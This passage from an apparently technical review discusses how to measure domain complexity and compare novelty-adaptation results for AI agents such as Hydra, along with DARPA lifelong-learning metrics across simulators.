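| Intrinsic | Task solution space | The possible paths through the task, and which of them succeed |
| Extrinsic | Performance space | How the agent's results turn into a score |
| Extrinsic | Goal space | The goals that the agent could have |
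| Extrinsic | Planning space | The plans that the agent could generate |
| Extrinsic | Skills space | The sensors, hardware, knowledge and reasoning that the agent needs |

The first two components can change in opposite directions. Adding a boulder to a maze makes the environment more complex because the maze now contains a new kind of object, but if the boulder blocks a wrong path, it simplifies the task solution space. Similarly, a city street contains far more than a chessboard, but a car that only has to move forward one yard has an easier task than a chess player facing a strong opponent.

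Doctor and colleagues suggest measuring three properties of these spaces. *Dimensionality* is their size, such as the number of possible states and actions. *Sparsity* is the rarity of successful paths. *Heterogeneity* is the variety of information an agent needs, and it is high when the same action has different effects in different states.

The framework identifies real causes of failure. In one of its examples, an underwater robot worked in a simulator, where every change in a sensor reading reflected a meaningful change in the world. In the sea, noise produced different readings for effectively the same situation, so a robot built for the simulator would keep replanning and could drift off course. The robot's developers solved the problem by grouping similar readings.

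But Doctor and colleagues propose a single complexity value for each domain without giving a formula for combining the components. Without weights, nobody can say whether the street or the chessboard is more complex, since each comes first on one component. Counting states doesn't work in CartPole or Angry Birds either, because positions and speeds vary continuously and the number of states is infinite. Doctor and colleagues list this problem among their open questions. The list of components has also changed, since a 2022 version did not include goal space.

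Their one worked measurement, which covers only CartPole, is the smallest number of layers a neural network needs to balance the pole under one strength of gravity after training under another. Networks needed more layers to reach higher performance, especially when gravity increased. The measurement is useful for comparisons within CartPole, but it doesn't apply to the Monopoly solver, which doesn't choose its moves with a neural network.

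Even with a good measure of complexity, evaluators would have to know how much a given amount of complexity should lower an agent's score. Doctor and colleagues leave open whether tasks in a more complex domain are always harder or only harder on average.

### One architecture, three agents

Running one agent everywhere might seem to get round these problems, since any difference in its results would have to come from the domains. Hydra comes close to this. In all three domains it uses the same planning software and the same basic method:

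1. It makes a plan using an explicit model of the world, and predicts what will happen.
2. It carries out the plan and measures how far events differ from the prediction.
3. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it searches for small changes to the model that would have predicted events better, with a preference for simple ones.
4. It plans with the revised model from then on.

Much of the rest is specific to each domain, as the table shows.

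| | CartPole++ | Science Birds | PogoStick |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the difference measures | Positions of the cart and pole | Which pigs survive, and how high birds fly | Mainly the number of objects held |
| Threshold | 0.009 | 10 | 2 |
| What Hydra can revise | Nine kinds of quantity, including masses, forces and gravity | Gravity, birds' speed and pigs' toughness | Yields of logs, platinum, diamonds and saplings |
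| Tasks it chooses between | One | Which pig to shoot first | Five, including trading and exploring |

Mohan and colleagues wrote separate rules for each domain to guide the planner. For Science Birds, they trained one program on 13,198 examples to recognise objects and another on about 15,000 examples to predict rewards. PogoStick needed neither, because the game supplies the name of every object. Developers also set the size of each revision by hand. To raise its estimate of gravity by 1, Hydra takes one step in CartPole++ and ten in Science Birds. The speed of Hydra's search therefore depends partly on choices separate from its general method.

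Some rebuilding for each game doesn't count against Hydra, because any agent has to know something about a game to play it. The lists of revisable quantities raise more doubt, because in the model-repair experiments the quantity that changed was always one that Hydra could revise. Mohan and colleagues describe the novelties they chose as ones that "we expect the adaptation method to detect and accommodate". Their results show that the method can work in three very different games, but not what share of unexpected changes it would handle in any of them.

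Hydra's results take a different form in each domain. In CartPole++, making the cart ten times as heavy cut Hydra's score to about 40% of the maximum, and it recovered to about 100% in as few as six games. In Science Birds, gravity increased after game 7 and Hydra had regained its earlier performance by game 28, although the timing varied a lot between the five trials. In PogoStick, Hydra updated its estimate of the log yield after a single game and scored higher than before. These results don't show that Hydra adapts best in PogoStick, because the change is easier to identify there. An unexpected log changes the inventory count by a whole number, whereas a bird could fall short for several reasons.

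Another Science Birds experiment shows that an agent can adapt and still fail many levels. Hydra normally shoots first at the pig it can reach with the lowest angle. In the changed levels, hitting that pig made a wooden platform collapse, and the falling blocks shielded the other pig. A version of Hydra that couldn't reorder its targets failed completely. The full version learned to shoot the pigs in the opposite order, but it passed only about half of the levels because the new first shot was harder and hit the pig about half of the time.

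Hydra found the right strategy in both Science Birds and CartPole++, but its score returned to the maximum only in CartPole++. Measured by score alone, its recovery would be about twice as large in CartPole++ as in Science Birds. The difference comes from Hydra's aim in Science Birds, which is not part of adaptation.

Mohan and colleagues ran a non-adapting copy of Hydra for the heavier cart and the collapsing platform, but plotted only the adapting agent for the gravity change in Science Birds and the extra logs in PogoStick. Without results from a non-adapting copy in all three domains, nobody can calculate what share of the possible recovery Hydra achieved in each.

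*Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes another system intended to work in any domain. Running both systems on the same novelties in the same games would be more informative than comparing either system's scores across games.

### Lifelong learning across simulators

Researchers on another DARPA programme, Lifelong Learning Machines, faced the same problem from 2018. Five teams built systems that learn a series of tasks, each in its own simulator: a house for robots, a world for drones, a driving simulator, an exploration game and the strategy game StarCraft II. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* describes the five measures that they shared:

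- *Performance maintenance* is the change in a system's score on a task since it first learned it.
- *Forward transfer* is its score on a new task after learning another task, divided by its score before.
- *Backward transfer* is the same ratio for a task it already knows.
- *Relative performance* compares it with a *single-task expert*, a system that trains on only one task for a similar time.
- *Sample efficiency* compares how quickly and how well the two systems learn.

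The evaluators dealt with the comparability problem mainly by comparing scores only within the same task and not trying to identify the best system. They set a threshold of 0 for performance maintenance and 1 for every other measure. A relative performance above 1 means that the system does better than the expert.

Thresholds are safer than the ratios themselves. With positive scores, adding a constant can move a ratio from 0.6 to 0.96, but it can never carry it past 1. The evaluators had good reason to worry about constants, because some systems scored close to zero and dividing by such scores gave enormous ratios. They moved the data away from zero, which avoids the enormous ratios but is itself an added constant. They also devised an alternative, the *contrast*:

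contrast = (a − b) / (a + b)

The contrast and SAIL-ON's shares are both defined even when one score is zero, but both depend on where the scale starts. Scores of 60 and 100 give a contrast of −0.25, but adding 900 points to each changes it to about −0.02.

One team ran the same learning algorithm on the same tasks in two simulators, L2Explorer and Roundworld, which has simpler objects and images. This came closer to a controlled comparison of domains than the Hydra developers' work did. The table gives means and standard deviations.

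| Measure | L2Explorer | Roundworld |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | −4 ± 11 | 15 ± 10 |
| Forward transfer | 4.6 ± 1.5 | 4.2 ± 1.6 |
| Backward transfer | 2.3 ± 1.6 | 2.7 ± 2.1 |
| Relative performance | 1.2 ± 0.6 | 5 ± 3.4 |
| Sample efficiency | 1.2 ± 0.6 | 5.8 ± 1 |

The two transfer measures barely changed, while both comparisons with the single-task expert rose more than fourfold. Part of this difference may come from the experts, since any other system would look good in Roundworld compared with an expert that learns little there. If the results had come from two different teams, readers would probably have concluded that the second team had a much better algorithm.

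Even meeting a threshold can reflect the tasks more than the system. In StarCraft II, four of the six tasks and variants involved combat with similar rewards, so the team expected high forward transfer even from a system with no special lifelong learning ability. *Latent Properties of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2022) argues that existing measures in general confound an algorithm's contribution with the structure of its tasks. It proposes a statistical model to estimate the two separately and tests the estimates on synthetic data.

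Novelty researchers could borrow the design of the L2Explorer experiment by building the same locked door and two keys in both NovGrid and Polycraft, then switching which key works. They would test the same agents in both, each alongside a copy that can't adapt. Because the task and the change would be the same, a difference in how much the agents recovered would show how much the simulator affects the score.
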